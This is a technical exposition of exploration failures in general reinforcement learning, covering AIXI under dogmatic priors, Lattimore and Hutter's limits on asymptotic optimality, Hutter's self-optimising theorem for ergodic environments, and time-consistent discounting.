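With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell. In the two-lever example with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the dogma is to always pull A, which pays 1/2, and the ordinary mixture is 99% sure that B always pays 1. An agent using the ordinary mixture would value trying B at 0.9945 and would pull it. The dogmatic agent multiplies that value by 0.01/1.01, which gives 0.0098, so it keeps pulling A, which it values at 0.5. It would try B only if A paid less than about 0.01.

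Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because the bound on the value of deviating holds for every discount function. In the earlier examples, a larger $\gamma$ lowered the threshold for exploring because later rewards could make up for those lost by experimenting. Here the agent expects no rewards after an experiment.

### Seven bits

The machine behind such a prior can be an ordinary universal machine with a small change to how it reads its programs. If the first seven bits are all 0, the new machine runs the rest of the program as usual. Otherwise it does the same, but replaces every percept with a reward of 0 from the agent's first deviation from $\pi$ onward. Random bits begin with seven zeros once in 128 times, so the ordinary mixture gets a weight of 1/128, or about 0.0078, and the version that penalizes deviation gets the rest. The new machine is still universal, because every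 program for the old machine works on it with seven zeros added in front.

A predictor would soon overcome a bias of this size. Seven observations that are each twice as likely under the truth as under the favoured alternative shift the odds by a factor of 128. The dogmatic agent would need only one observation, since a positive reward after a deviation would refute $\nu$ completely, but it has to deviate to receive that reward.

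The agent still learns well in other respects. Leike reworked the proof in 2016 to also cover classes that do not contain their own mixture. He pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically along $\pi$ and turns into hell after a deviation. As the agent follows $\pi$, weight shifts as usual from pairs that predict badly to pairs that predict well, and only the split within each pair stays fixed. On-policy value convergence still holds, so the agent ends up with an accurate estimate of the value of $\pi$.

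*AIXIjs* (2017), a browser-based test bed for reinforcement learning agents, demonstrates this in a maze that contains a dispenser of large rewards. The agent starts in a corner, and its prior makes it believe, with high probability but not certainty, that the adjacent squares are traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It loses 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. The maze has no traps, but the agent waits there for the whole run. The experiment used a small hand-built class of environments, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test AIXI itself. It does show that a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on a very poor policy. If we rescale the rewards so that the trap gives 0 and the dispenser's reward of 100 becomes 1, waiting is worth only about 0.04.

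### Imitating any policy

A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly what any chosen computable policy earns, in every environment. The proof uses discounting. For $\gamma = 0.9$, whatever happens after the first 44 steps changes the initial value by less than 0.01. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and the ordinary mixture gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them, so some $\varepsilon$ lies below all of these values. With that $\varepsilon$, AIXI copies $\pi$ for 44 steps no matter what it sees. (This $\varepsilon$ may have to be far smaller than 0.01, and then the bias costs more than 7 bits.)

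If the policy's rewards don't approach zero, AIXI can imitate it forever. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for each error. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 per bit on average. With the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI also earns 1/3, although random guessing would earn 1/2. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward forever.

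The result also undermines a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure averages an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses another universal prior, and under some priors doing nothing scores almost the maximum. Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of prior.

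The dogmatic prior does not always trap the agent. The agent may break out once it expects less than $\varepsilon$ from its dogma, and in the prediction task AIXI succeeds if it looks only one step ahead. Leike and Hutter explain that such a short-sighted agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. When the dogma prescribes a wrong prediction, an agent with a long horizon makes it anyway, to protect the rewards from later correct predictions. An agent that counts only the current reward expects nothing from obeying, so it has nothing to lose by trying the other bit. A short horizon would not free the agent from a bandit arm that yields 1/2 at every pull, because in $\nu$ the punishment begins with the pull that deviates.

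Some classes of environments also let a Bayes agent overcome any prior bias, provided that its prior covers only environments of that class.

### How this differs from Orseau's result

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites Orseau together with Leike and Hutter for the claim that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal action. This is accurate for the dogmatic prior but understates Orseau's theorem, in which every universal prior fails.

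In Orseau's theorem, the environment may be unusual, and the agent may have learned a great deal before it stops exploring. Leike and Hutter instead construct a prior that makes the agent follow a given policy from the first step. The agent then fails to explore in any environment where that policy earns a modest reward and a better one exists, including a simple two-armed bandit, although a better prior would prevent this.

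### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that nobody would use such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but a definition of "natural" is hard to find. Hutter had suggested in 2005 that some reference machine should need only a short translator to run the chosen machine's programs. One could also demand that the chosen machine need only a short translator to run the reference machine's programs. Leike lists how many extra bits an ordinary program, written for the reference machine, needs on the machines behind three bad priors:

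| Bad prior | Effect | Extra bits per ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | An AIXI with a lifetime of $m$ steps values all policies equally | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior | AIXI follows $\pi$ while it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from it | 7 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
| Gödel prior | AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, never acts | 0 |

The machine for the indifference prior uses the first $m$ bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. For a long lifetime, a limit on these extra bits easily excludes this machine. The limit excludes the dogmatic machine only if it is very strict, because a tolerance of $c$ bits allows a dogma with $\varepsilon = 2^{-c}$. Hutter's own condition also allows a simple dogma, since the translator that the reference machine needs mainly has to describe $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. The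 Gödel prior passes any limit on the bits in the table. Its machine behaves exactly like the ordinary one, but AIXItl runs only programs that it can prove sound, and the proofs it needs do not exist on this machine. Leike and Hutter also point out that the approach only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid the need to choose a reference machine. An ordinary machine gives a string of a million random bits a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, but a machine with that string built in as its shortest program gives it more than 1/2. The second machine can emulate the first with one extra bit, while the first needs about a million bits to emulate the second. Müller therefore proposed a random walk in which coin flips decide which machine the current one emulates next. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies,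 they would measure how natural each machine is.

The walk doesn't settle, because Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each of which almost always emulates a slightly modified copy of itself, and a walk that enters this chain has at least a 28.9% chance of never coming back. He also argues that every similar attempt must fail, because strings are only names for things, and consistently renaming the outputs of all machines gives an equally good candidate for the natural set.

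Even a successful search of this kind might not have excluded simple dogmas. For some restricted sets of machines, the long-run frequencies exist. Müller proves that if one machine can emulate another with $n$ bits, the second has at least $2^{-n}$ times the frequency of the first. This bound allows his million-bit machine to be extremely rare, but it doesn't allow a machine with a short dogma to be that rare.

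Averaging over all machines with arbitrary weights fails for another reason. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves for sequence prediction that these averages are exactly the universal priors. A badly biased universal prior is therefore also such an average, for some choice of weights.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues more practically that the exact choice of machine matters little if everyone agrees on one that can run the others they need with short interpreters. This is reasonable for induction, the paper's subject, because the remaining constants are small, but a small constant is enough to produce a dogmatic prior.

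### A better prior or forced exploration

In a LessWrong discussion titled *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, some participants thought that using any ordinary programming language, such as C++, would avoid the problem if nobody added anything odd to it. Others shared the intuition but pointed out that nobody had proved it.

One participant proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try many actions. This would work against the threat described above, since a single forced deviation with a positive reward refutes it. Another replied that some false beliefs would survive any such training, such as the belief that blowing up the sun would make wonderful things happen. The dogmatic construction can survive it too, because if $\nu$ punishes deviations only after step $T$, a learning phase that ends at $T$ produces no evidence against $\nu$.

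The same critic rejected a minimum rate of exploration that would apply whatever the prior. Two theories of physics might fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could decide between them might destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run it has to depend on how probable that theory is. The critic argued that the designer should find a prior under which the agent explores sensibly and then let it maximise expected reward. Such an agent still fails to become optimal in some computable environments, by Orseau's theorem. The critic accepted this failure because an agent that is certain to find the truth in every environment has to try everything at some point, including actions that will probably kill it.

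## Lattimore and Hutter's up-and-down environments: limits on every agent

A better prior or forced exploration can solve only part of the problem, because some of it does not come from Bayesian planning. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter proved three limits on what any deterministic policy can achieve in the class of all computable environments. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history. AIXI is deterministic except when equally good actions tie.

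The environments in the proofs are also deterministic. This makes the limits stronger, because a policy that fails in one of these simple environments also fails in any larger class of environments that includes it. The agent has only two actions, "up" and "down", and observes only its rewards.

### A prize behind an unbroken run

In the environment $\mu$, up pays 1/2 and down pays 0 at every step. The best policy always plays up and has value 1/2.

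A twin environment $\nu_T$ is identical to $\mu$ before step $T$. From then on, up still gives a reward of 1/2. Down still gives 0 until the agent completes a long enough unbroken run of downs that begins at $T$ or later. The last down of that run gives 1, and so does every down after it. A run that begins at step $t$ must cover at least a quarter of the discount weight remaining at that point, which takes $H_t(3/4)$ steps. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the run is three steps long, because $0.9^3 = 0.729$ is the first power below 3/4.

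Suppose that a deterministic policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in $\mu$. Whenever it begins a complete run, at least a quarter of the weight falls on steps that pay 0, and the rest falls on steps that pay at most 1/2. At that moment its value is therefore

$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \le \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{8}$$

and its gap is at least 1/8. If $\pi$ made complete runs infinitely often, the gap would keep returning to 1/8 and could not converge to zero. So $\pi$ makes only finitely many, and we can choose a $T$ later than the start of the last one.

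Now put the same policy in $\nu_T$. It never completes a run after $T$, so it receives exactly the rewards it would have received in $\mu$, takes the same actions and never unlocks the prize. Its value is at most 1/2. An agent that plays down at every step from $t \ge T$ on waits through steps that carry at most a quarter of the weight and then receives 1 forever, so its value is at least 3/4. From $T$ on, the gap therefore satisfies

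$$V^*_{\nu_T}(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_{\nu_T}(h_{<t}) \ge \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, playing down forever is worth 0.81, and the gap is at least 0.31.

A program for $\nu_T$ needs the number $T$, but $T$ does not have to be computable from the policy. The program also has to calculate the horizon, so the discount function must be computable. Lattimore and Hutter think that some incomputable discount functions probably allow strong asymptotic optimality, but they expect these to be pathological.

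This argument does not depend on what the agent believes. A deterministic agent fails in $\mu$ if it keeps making complete runs and in some $\nu_T$ if it stops. Orseau's theorem explains why AIXI in particular stops, but a deterministic agent that did not stop would also fail to meet the strong standard.

Under geometric discounting, even a single down in $\mu$ opens a gap of at least $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.9$, so a strongly optimal policy would eventually have to stop choosing down. The proof uses whole runs because it also has to cover discount functions under which a single step matters less and less over time. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, for example, the next step carries only $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight at age $t$. An isolated down then loses almost no value when $t$ is large, but a complete run still loses at least 1/8.

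### An environment that runs the agent's program

The weak standard allows mistakes if they are rare enough, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy meets even this standard for the class of all computable environments.

The environment in the proof contains a copy of the agent's program. At each step it calculates which action the policy takes after the current history, then gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The policy earns 0 at every step, while a policy that always did the opposite would earn 1. The gap is 1 at every step, so averaging over time does not reduce it. The environment does not use the discount function, so the proof works for every discount function. Lattimore and Hutter describe the idea as old and cite Shane Legg's 2006 work on prediction.

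This argument applies to AIXItl and any other deterministic approximation that a computer could run, but not to AIXI itself. AIXI is incomputable, so an environment that calculated its actions would not belong to the class.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) left open whether randomising could help an agent meet the weak standard, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a simple modification extends the limit to randomised policies, at least for the strong standard. For example, the environment can calculate the probabilities of the policy's two actions and give a reward of 1 only for the less likely one. The agent's expected reward is then at most 1/2 per step, or slightly more if the environment can only approximate the probabilities. An agent that always took the less likely action would receive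 1 per step. The gap is therefore at least about 1/2 at every step, so computable randomised policies fail the weak standard as well.

The result matters less in practice than it may seem, because the bad environment has to be built against one particular agent, and its program is about as long as the agent's. Lattimore and Hutter argue that the world is generally not adversarial in this way, except when the environment is itself a learning agent. In that case they foresee a race towards ever greater complexity on both sides.

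A weakly optimal agent can, in one sense, be easier to compute than AIXI, even though it has a better long-run guarantee. Leike constructs one that is limit computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses at each action that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. He also proves that AIXI is not limit computable.

### When a test takes as long as the agent has lived

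The remaining theorem applies to every deterministic policy, computable or not, but only to an agent whose horizon grows quickly. Lattimore and Hutter use the discount function $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, under which an agent of age $t$ puts half of its remaining weight on the next $t$ steps. At age 1,000 that half covers the next 1,000 steps, and at age one million it covers the next million.

In a new environment $\mu$, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, so trying down loses less reward than before. The twin $\nu_T$ gives the same rewards until the agent has played down without a break from some step $t \ge T$ until step $2t$. From step $2t$ on, down gives a reward of 1.

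In $\mu$, an agent that begins a complete run at step 1,000 loses 1/4 per step until step 2,000. At the start, these steps carry about half of the agent's discount weight, so its gap is about 1/8. The gap shrinks as the run nears its end, but is still about 1/16 at step 1,500. Averaged over the agent's first 2,000 steps, the gap is about 1/16 even if the agent makes no other mistakes. Part of this comes from the steps before 1,000, because the agent's value at those steps already includes the coming loss. The average is about the same for a run from step one million to step two million. The proof uses a cruder lower bound of 1/64, which is enough.

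If a policy makes such runs infinitely often, its average gap keeps returning to at least 1/64, so it is not weakly optimal in $\mu$. If it makes only finitely many, choose $T$ after the start of the last one. In $\nu_T$ the policy never unlocks the prize and has a value of at most 1/2, whereas playing down from step $t$ on has value

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

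The gap is therefore at least 1/8 at every step from $T$ on, and so the average cannot go to zero either.

Under geometric discounting, an agent can avoid this dilemma. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a test that covers 99% of the discount weight takes 44 steps at any age. An agent that ran one such test each time its age doubled would run about 20 in its first million steps, using less than 0.1% of its time. Lattimore and Hutter used rare bursts of exploration to build a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting. They had not expected that whether such a policy exists would depend on how far ahead the agent looks.

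So the reason AIXI fails the weak standard depends on its discount function. With geometric discounting, the failure is due to AIXI's design, because a different agent meets the standard. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, every deterministic agent fails.

### Whole horizons, infinitely often

Both pairs of twins, like Leike's corridor, require an agent to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time and to keep doing so forever. Shorter runs produce the same rewards in both environments, however often the agent makes them. In the twin with three-step runs, an agent that played down at every other step would play it half a million times in its first million steps and learn nothing about the prize.

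The length of a whole horizon depends on how small the gap has to be, and asymptotic optimality requires the gap to fall below every positive $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the tests must grow from 44 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 88 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, so even an agent with a fixed discount factor has to run longer and longer tests over time.

In $\mu$, where there is no prize, every one of these tests is a mistake. Leike concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to make bad mistakes infinitely often. A deterministic agent that makes them fails the strong standard, which applies at each moment separately, because at the start of a test the loss covers a large part of the weight the agent gives to future rewards, however old the agent is. The weak standard depends on the fraction of its life the agent has spent on tests, so the agent can still meet it if its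 horizon grows more slowly than its age.

Lattimore and Hutter expected their far-sighted example to generalise to any computable discount function whose horizon exceeds some fixed fraction of the agent's age infinitely often. Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, his thesis, proved a theorem of this kind. As Leike states it, a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments only if

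$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon)}{t} \to 0 \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

The horizon may grow without limit, but it has to become negligible compared with the agent's age. Three discount functions show the difference. The table gives the number of steps in $H_t(0.01)$:

| Weight of the reward at step $k$ | Age 100 | Age 10,000 | Age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^k$ | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | about 110 | about 940 | about 9,200 |
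| $1/(k(k+1))$ | 9,900 | 990,000 | 99,000,000 |

With the weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, a test takes longer than the agent's age at age 100, but less than 1% of its age at age one million. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon is always 99 times the agent's age. A steeper power of $k$ changes only this factor. For weights proportional to $1/k^3$, the horizon is still about 9 times the age, so the theorem excludes these weights too.

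This condition is nearly exact. BayesExp, a Bayes agent with added phases of exploration, is weakly optimal if its horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The limit is awkward because Lattimore and Hutter wanted to allow growing horizons, partly to reflect that people generally become less short-sighted as they age. Removing discounting altogether does not help. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that an agent could add up its rewards without discounting them. Lattimore and Hutter observe that all their impossibility results also hold in that setting, and that their weakly optimal policy loses its guarantee there.

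### What the proofs leave open

The argument against strong optimality depends on the policy being deterministic. A deterministic policy either explores at a given step or doesn't, and if it does, the whole loss in reward counts towards the gap. The value of a randomised policy is an average over its own future choices, so a small chance of exploring lowers it only slightly. Cohen and colleagues point out that the probability of exploring can go to zero while the agent still explores infinitely often, for instance if it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$.

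If the agent goes down with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, its chance of three downs in a row is about $1/t^3$. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent completes only finitely many three-step runs. If the probability is instead $1/\ln t$ (starting from step 3, where it first drops below 1), the chance of a complete run is about $1/(\ln t)^3$. These chances add up to infinity, and the agent decides independently at each step, so it completes infinitely many runs with probability 1.

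Suppose this agent plays up the rest of the time and switches to down for good once it has received a reward of 1. In $\mu$, its gap is about 0.036 at age one million and keeps shrinking towards zero. In every $\nu_T$, it finds the prize with probability 1, after which its gap is zero. It is therefore strongly optimal in $\mu$ and every $\nu_T$, which is impossible for a deterministic agent.

The agent must not commit to finishing a run, because its value would then drop by a fixed amount each time it began one, as it does for a deterministic policy. Even after two downs in a row, the agent plays a third only with probability $1/\ln t$. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, also makes a new decision at each step, and it is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon stays bounded.

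This does not work for the far-sighted agent, because it would need a thousand downs in a row at age 1,000 and a million at age one million, and independent choices with a shrinking probability of down almost never produce such runs. It could instead use the doubling blocks from the earlier comparison of the weak standard with optimality in mean, and play down throughout block $n$ with probability $1/n$. If it also switches to down once it finds the prize, it is asymptotically optimal in mean in $\mu$ and all its twins, but it fails the weak standard in $\mu$, as in that comparison. Leike's results include an agent that is optimal in mean in every computable environment under any computable discount function. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard, but they have no proof.

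A designer might also accept a small permanent gap. Kim and Lee read the 2011 proof as showing that no deterministic policy can keep its gap below a tolerance smaller than 1/4. But the proof gives a gap of at least 1/4 in $\nu_T$ only for a policy that has stopped testing. A policy with a tolerance of 0.2 need not stop, since for $\gamma = 0.9$ a complete three-step run in $\mu$ lowers its value by only about 0.14. As written, the proof therefore excludes only tolerances below 1/8. If the run must have a third of the weight, a test lowers the value by at least 1/6 and the gap in the twin is also at least 1/6, which excludes every tolerance below 1/6. This bound is weaker than 1/4, but it still shows that a deterministic policy can't achieve an arbitrarily small gap. Kim and Lee's agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability at each step, and with a suitable predictor it can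 meet any positive tolerance.

To defeat every policy, the proofs also need a class of environments that contains a twin for arbitrarily late values of $T$. If the designer knows that the prize becomes available before step 1,000 or never, a single complete run after step 1,000 shows whether it is available, and a deterministic agent can act optimally from then on.

The argument against computable agents similarly needs a class that contains an environment built around the agent's own program. Lattimore and Hutter note that a computer with a random number generator could run their weakly optimal policy if every environment in the class were computable and some program could list them all. No program can list exactly the computable environments, but many smaller classes can be listed. Their example is the class of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, fixed transitions and rational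 rewards.

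## Ergodic environments and horizons that grow

Markov decision processes with finitely many states are the best-known environments in which a Bayes agent learns to act optimally. In 2002, eight years before Orseau's result, Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a Bayes agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in such a process if the agent can always return to every state, its horizon grows without bound, and its prior covers only processes of this kind. The result holds for any choice of positive prior weights.

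### The self-optimising theorem

Hutter derived this from a more general theorem about any class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments. Suppose there is a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, one for each step, such that for every environment $\nu$ in the class

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_t}_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

Then the Bayes agent's gap in the true environment also goes to zero. Policy $\pi_t$ takes over at step $t$ and only has to perform well from then on, so the policies need not fit together into one plan. Hutter called these policies self-optimising.

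The Bayes agent can fail to learn to act optimally in a class where another agent succeeds, although Hutter described his result in nearly these words: "if any agent can learn to act optimally in a class, the Bayes agent can too". The two levers from the start are an example. An agent that tries lever B at step 1 and then keeps to the better lever has no gap from step 2 on, whether or not B is good. The Bayes agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 5% belief that B is good pulls A forever, so if B is good, the agent's gap stays at 1/2.

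The mistake is about which policy produces the history $h_{<t}$. Leike calls the theorem a "source of great confusion" because its best-known statement leaves this unclear. In his version, some policy $\pi$ produces the history by acting in the true environment $\mu$, and both the condition and the conclusion are about that history. To conclude something about the Bayes agent's own history, we have to check the condition on the histories that the Bayes agent itself produces, not on histories that each $\pi_t$ would have produced. Hutter had already remarked on this in 2002, writing that one usually has to prove the condition for all histories because the Bayes agent's history is hard to characterise.

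In the lever example, the Bayes agent's history contains only A. Let $\pi_t$ try B at step $t$ and then keep to the better lever. If B is good, the gap of $\pi_t$ is zero. If B is bad, $\pi_t$ loses a reward of 1/2 at one step, so its gap is half that step's share of the discount weight. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.05 for every $t$. Putting off trying B doesn't help, because the policy then has a large gap where B is good. So the condition fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the share of a single step shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the gap of $\pi_t$ goes to zero in both environments and the Bayes agent becomes optimal.

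The proof is short. Leaving out the history, we have

$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big)$$

The first step holds because it adds the gaps in the other environments, and no gap is negative. The second holds because the Bayes agent maximises the weighted average of the values, so its average gap is at most that of $\pi_t$. The gaps on the right all go to zero, so their average does too (an infinite class needs an extra lemma here). When the environment is random, unlucky percepts can lower the weight of $\mu$, but with probability 1 the weight doesn't go to zero. Dividing by this weight gives the result.

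The theorem also applies to histories that another policy produces. If that policy explores enough, a Bayes agent that takes over from it acts almost optimally. This suggests running an exploratory policy first and switching to the Bayes agent later. But Leike points out that the designer would have to know the true environment to tell when the Bayes agent's gap has become small enough.

### Processes without traps

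Hutter calls a Markov decision process ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Many authors, including Leike, require every policy to do so. Leike calls a process *weakly communicating* if, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in a finite expected time. With finitely many states, this is equivalent to Hutter's condition. A building where no door locks behind the agent satisfies it, even though the agent could stay in one room forever. Every bandit also satisfies it, because a bandit has only one state.

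For this class, each of Hutter's policies $\pi_t$ ignores the history, takes random actions for a while, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. It therefore works equally well after any history, including the Bayes agent's own, so Hutter does not have to describe what the Bayes agent does.

The random phase can be long. In a process with $S$ states and $A$ actions whose smallest non-zero transition probability is $p$, random actions reach any given state within $S-1$ steps with probability at least $(p/A)^{S-1}$. For 5 states, 2 actions and $p = 0.1$, this bound is $0.05^4$, or one in 160,000, so a single visit may take 640,000 steps on average. Most processes of this size are much easier to explore than this worst case. The proof relies only on this average being finite and independent of the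 agent's age.

In the version with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter's policy acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps. The estimates then have an error of about $m^{-1/3}$, and the random phase takes up the same fraction of the lifetime. With a lifetime of a million steps, 10,000 are random, and estimation error and random actions each lose about 1% of the reward, up to a constant that depends on the process. If the class is finite, the Bayes agent's average reward converges at least this fast, but the bound on its loss is $1/w(\mu)$ times as large, where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight on the true environment. A weight of 5% makes the bound 20 times as large.

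With discounting, the random phase costs whatever share of the remaining weight falls on it. Hutter requires

$$\frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t} \to 1$$

so that an old agent gives neighbouring steps nearly equal weight. Any fixed number of steps then takes up a vanishing share, and the random phase can even grow, if it grows slowly enough. The weights $1/k^2$ meet the condition. Under geometric discounting, the ratio is $\gamma$ at every age.

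The conclusion is false for geometric discounting, as the levers show. Leike adds that a dogmatic prior can trap the agent here too. An ergodic process has no hell, but it can have a long punishment. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that pulling B leads through 44 states without reward before it gets back to the levers. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those 44 steps carry 99% of the agent's remaining discount weight at any age. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, they carry half of the remaining weight at age 44 but only 0.4% at age 10,000. In a finite process where the agent can always get back, any such punishment has a finite expected length, which eventually becomes negligible if the horizon keeps growing.

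The theorem's condition has to hold for every $\nu$ in the class, so an ergodic true environment is not enough. AIXI's class contains environments where random actions lead to hell. There, $\pi_t$ may end up with nothing, while staying put would have been worth 1/2. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can therefore stay in the corner of a harmless maze under any discount function. To get Hutter's guarantee, the designer has to give environments with traps a prior weight of exactly zero.

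### How a longer horizon brings the agent back

Here are the three discount schedules from before, with the belief $q$ that the agent needs before a walk down the three-step corridor can be worthwhile:

| Weight of the reward at step $k$ | $H_t(0.01)$ at age 10,000 | $H_t(0.01)$ at age 1,000,000 | $q$ needed at age 10,000 | $q$ needed at age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $0.9^k$ | 44 | 44 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
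| Subgeometric, $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | about 942 | about 9,231 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| Power, $1/(k(k+1))$ | 990,000 | 99,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |

(For the subgeometric schedule, the remaining weight is about $2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, which gives a horizon of $-2\sqrt{t}\ln\varepsilon + (\ln\varepsilon)^2$. The formula that Leike prints lacks the factor 2 and would give about half these lengths.)

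With two levers, we can calculate exactly when a Bayes agent gives in. Let $p$ be its belief that B is good. It tries B as soon as waiting another step no longer pays, which happens when

$$\frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t} > \frac{1-2p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.05$ the right-hand side is 18/19, or 0.947. The geometric agent's ratio is always 0.9, so it never tries B. The subgeometric agent tries B at step 103, and the agent with power weights does so at step 36 or 37, which are equally good. If $p$ were one in a million, the agent with power weights would wait until about step two million. Because the ratio goes to 1 for these two agents, any positive belief is eventually large enough to make them try B, which is why the prior weights don't matter in Hutter's theorem.

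The corridor that may unlock is harder, because each failed test also lowers the agent's belief. For any discount function and a corridor of $n$ steps, the threshold for testing is

$$q > \frac{\Gamma_t}{\Gamma_{t+n}} - 1$$

With power weights and $n = 3$, this is $3/t$. Under the prior that halves the weight with each unlocking time, the power agent makes its first test at step 13. If the door is still locked, the agent is home again at step 16 and assigns probability 1/8,193 to the door ever unlocking. The geometric agent gives up forever at a much higher belief. The power agent's belief also stays constant while it waits at home, but its threshold keeps falling and drops below 1/8,193 just after step 24,579. Waiting longer still reduces the loss from testing, so the agent doesn't set out again until step 49,159.

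The agent now finds the door unlocked whether that happens at time 20 or time 50,000. In the second case, though, it finds out only at its third test, which comes at a step whose number has about 14,800 digits. The agent is still strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, because it tests infinitely often if the door never opens, and the reward it loses to each test, as a share of its value, goes to zero. The delays are this extreme because of the prior. With the fatter-tailed prior of Cohen and colleagues, the time step of each test would be a roughly constant multiple of the previous one.

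All of this depends on the length of the test staying fixed while the horizon grows. Orseau's corridor lengthens with the horizon, and AIXI would test only if a probability exceeded a threshold of at least $t-1$, which is impossible from step 2 on. So no horizon schedule solves AIXI's exploration problem in the class of all computable environments.

### Growing the horizon without changing plans

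A designer who wants a growing horizon might let the agent look further ahead each time it replans, or raise $\gamma$ a little every year. Both make the agent abandon its plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) identifies exactly which schedules avoid this.

They let the agent have a separate list of weights at every age. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that it gives at age $k$ to the reward at step $t$. The schedule is time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent still wants to carry out at each later age what it planned earlier. They prove that this holds exactly when each list is a multiple of the first:

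$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k, \text{ with some } \alpha_k > 0$$

A constant factor doesn't change how plans compare, so such an agent never changes its mind. Conversely, suppose the agent must choose between a reward at step $t_1$ and another at a later step $t_2$, with their sizes set so that it is indifferent at age 1. If the ratio of the two weights is different at age $k$, the agent is no longer indifferent, and a tiny change to one of the rewards will make it choose one option at age 1 and the other at age $k$.

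Economists often use weights that depend only on the delay $t-k$. Among these, only geometric discounting is consistent, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. A consistent schedule with a growing horizon has to attach the weights to dates instead, as every schedule in the table does. For example, the reward at step 1,000 gets the weight $1/(1{,}000 \cdot 1{,}001)$ whether the agent is one step old or 999. An agent whose $\gamma$ rises with age isn't consistent, because the ratio between neighbouring weights changes. An agent with a moving planning limit, such as $m_k = k^2$ at step $k$, isn't consistent either, and Hutter warns that it can perform very poorly.

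Hyperbolic discounting, with weights $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, is the usual model of how people's preferences change inconsistently over time. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. With $\kappa = 1$ per day, \$110 in 31 days is worth \$3.44 today and \$100 in 30 days is worth \$3.23, while \$110 tomorrow is worth \$55 and \$100 today is worth its full \$100.

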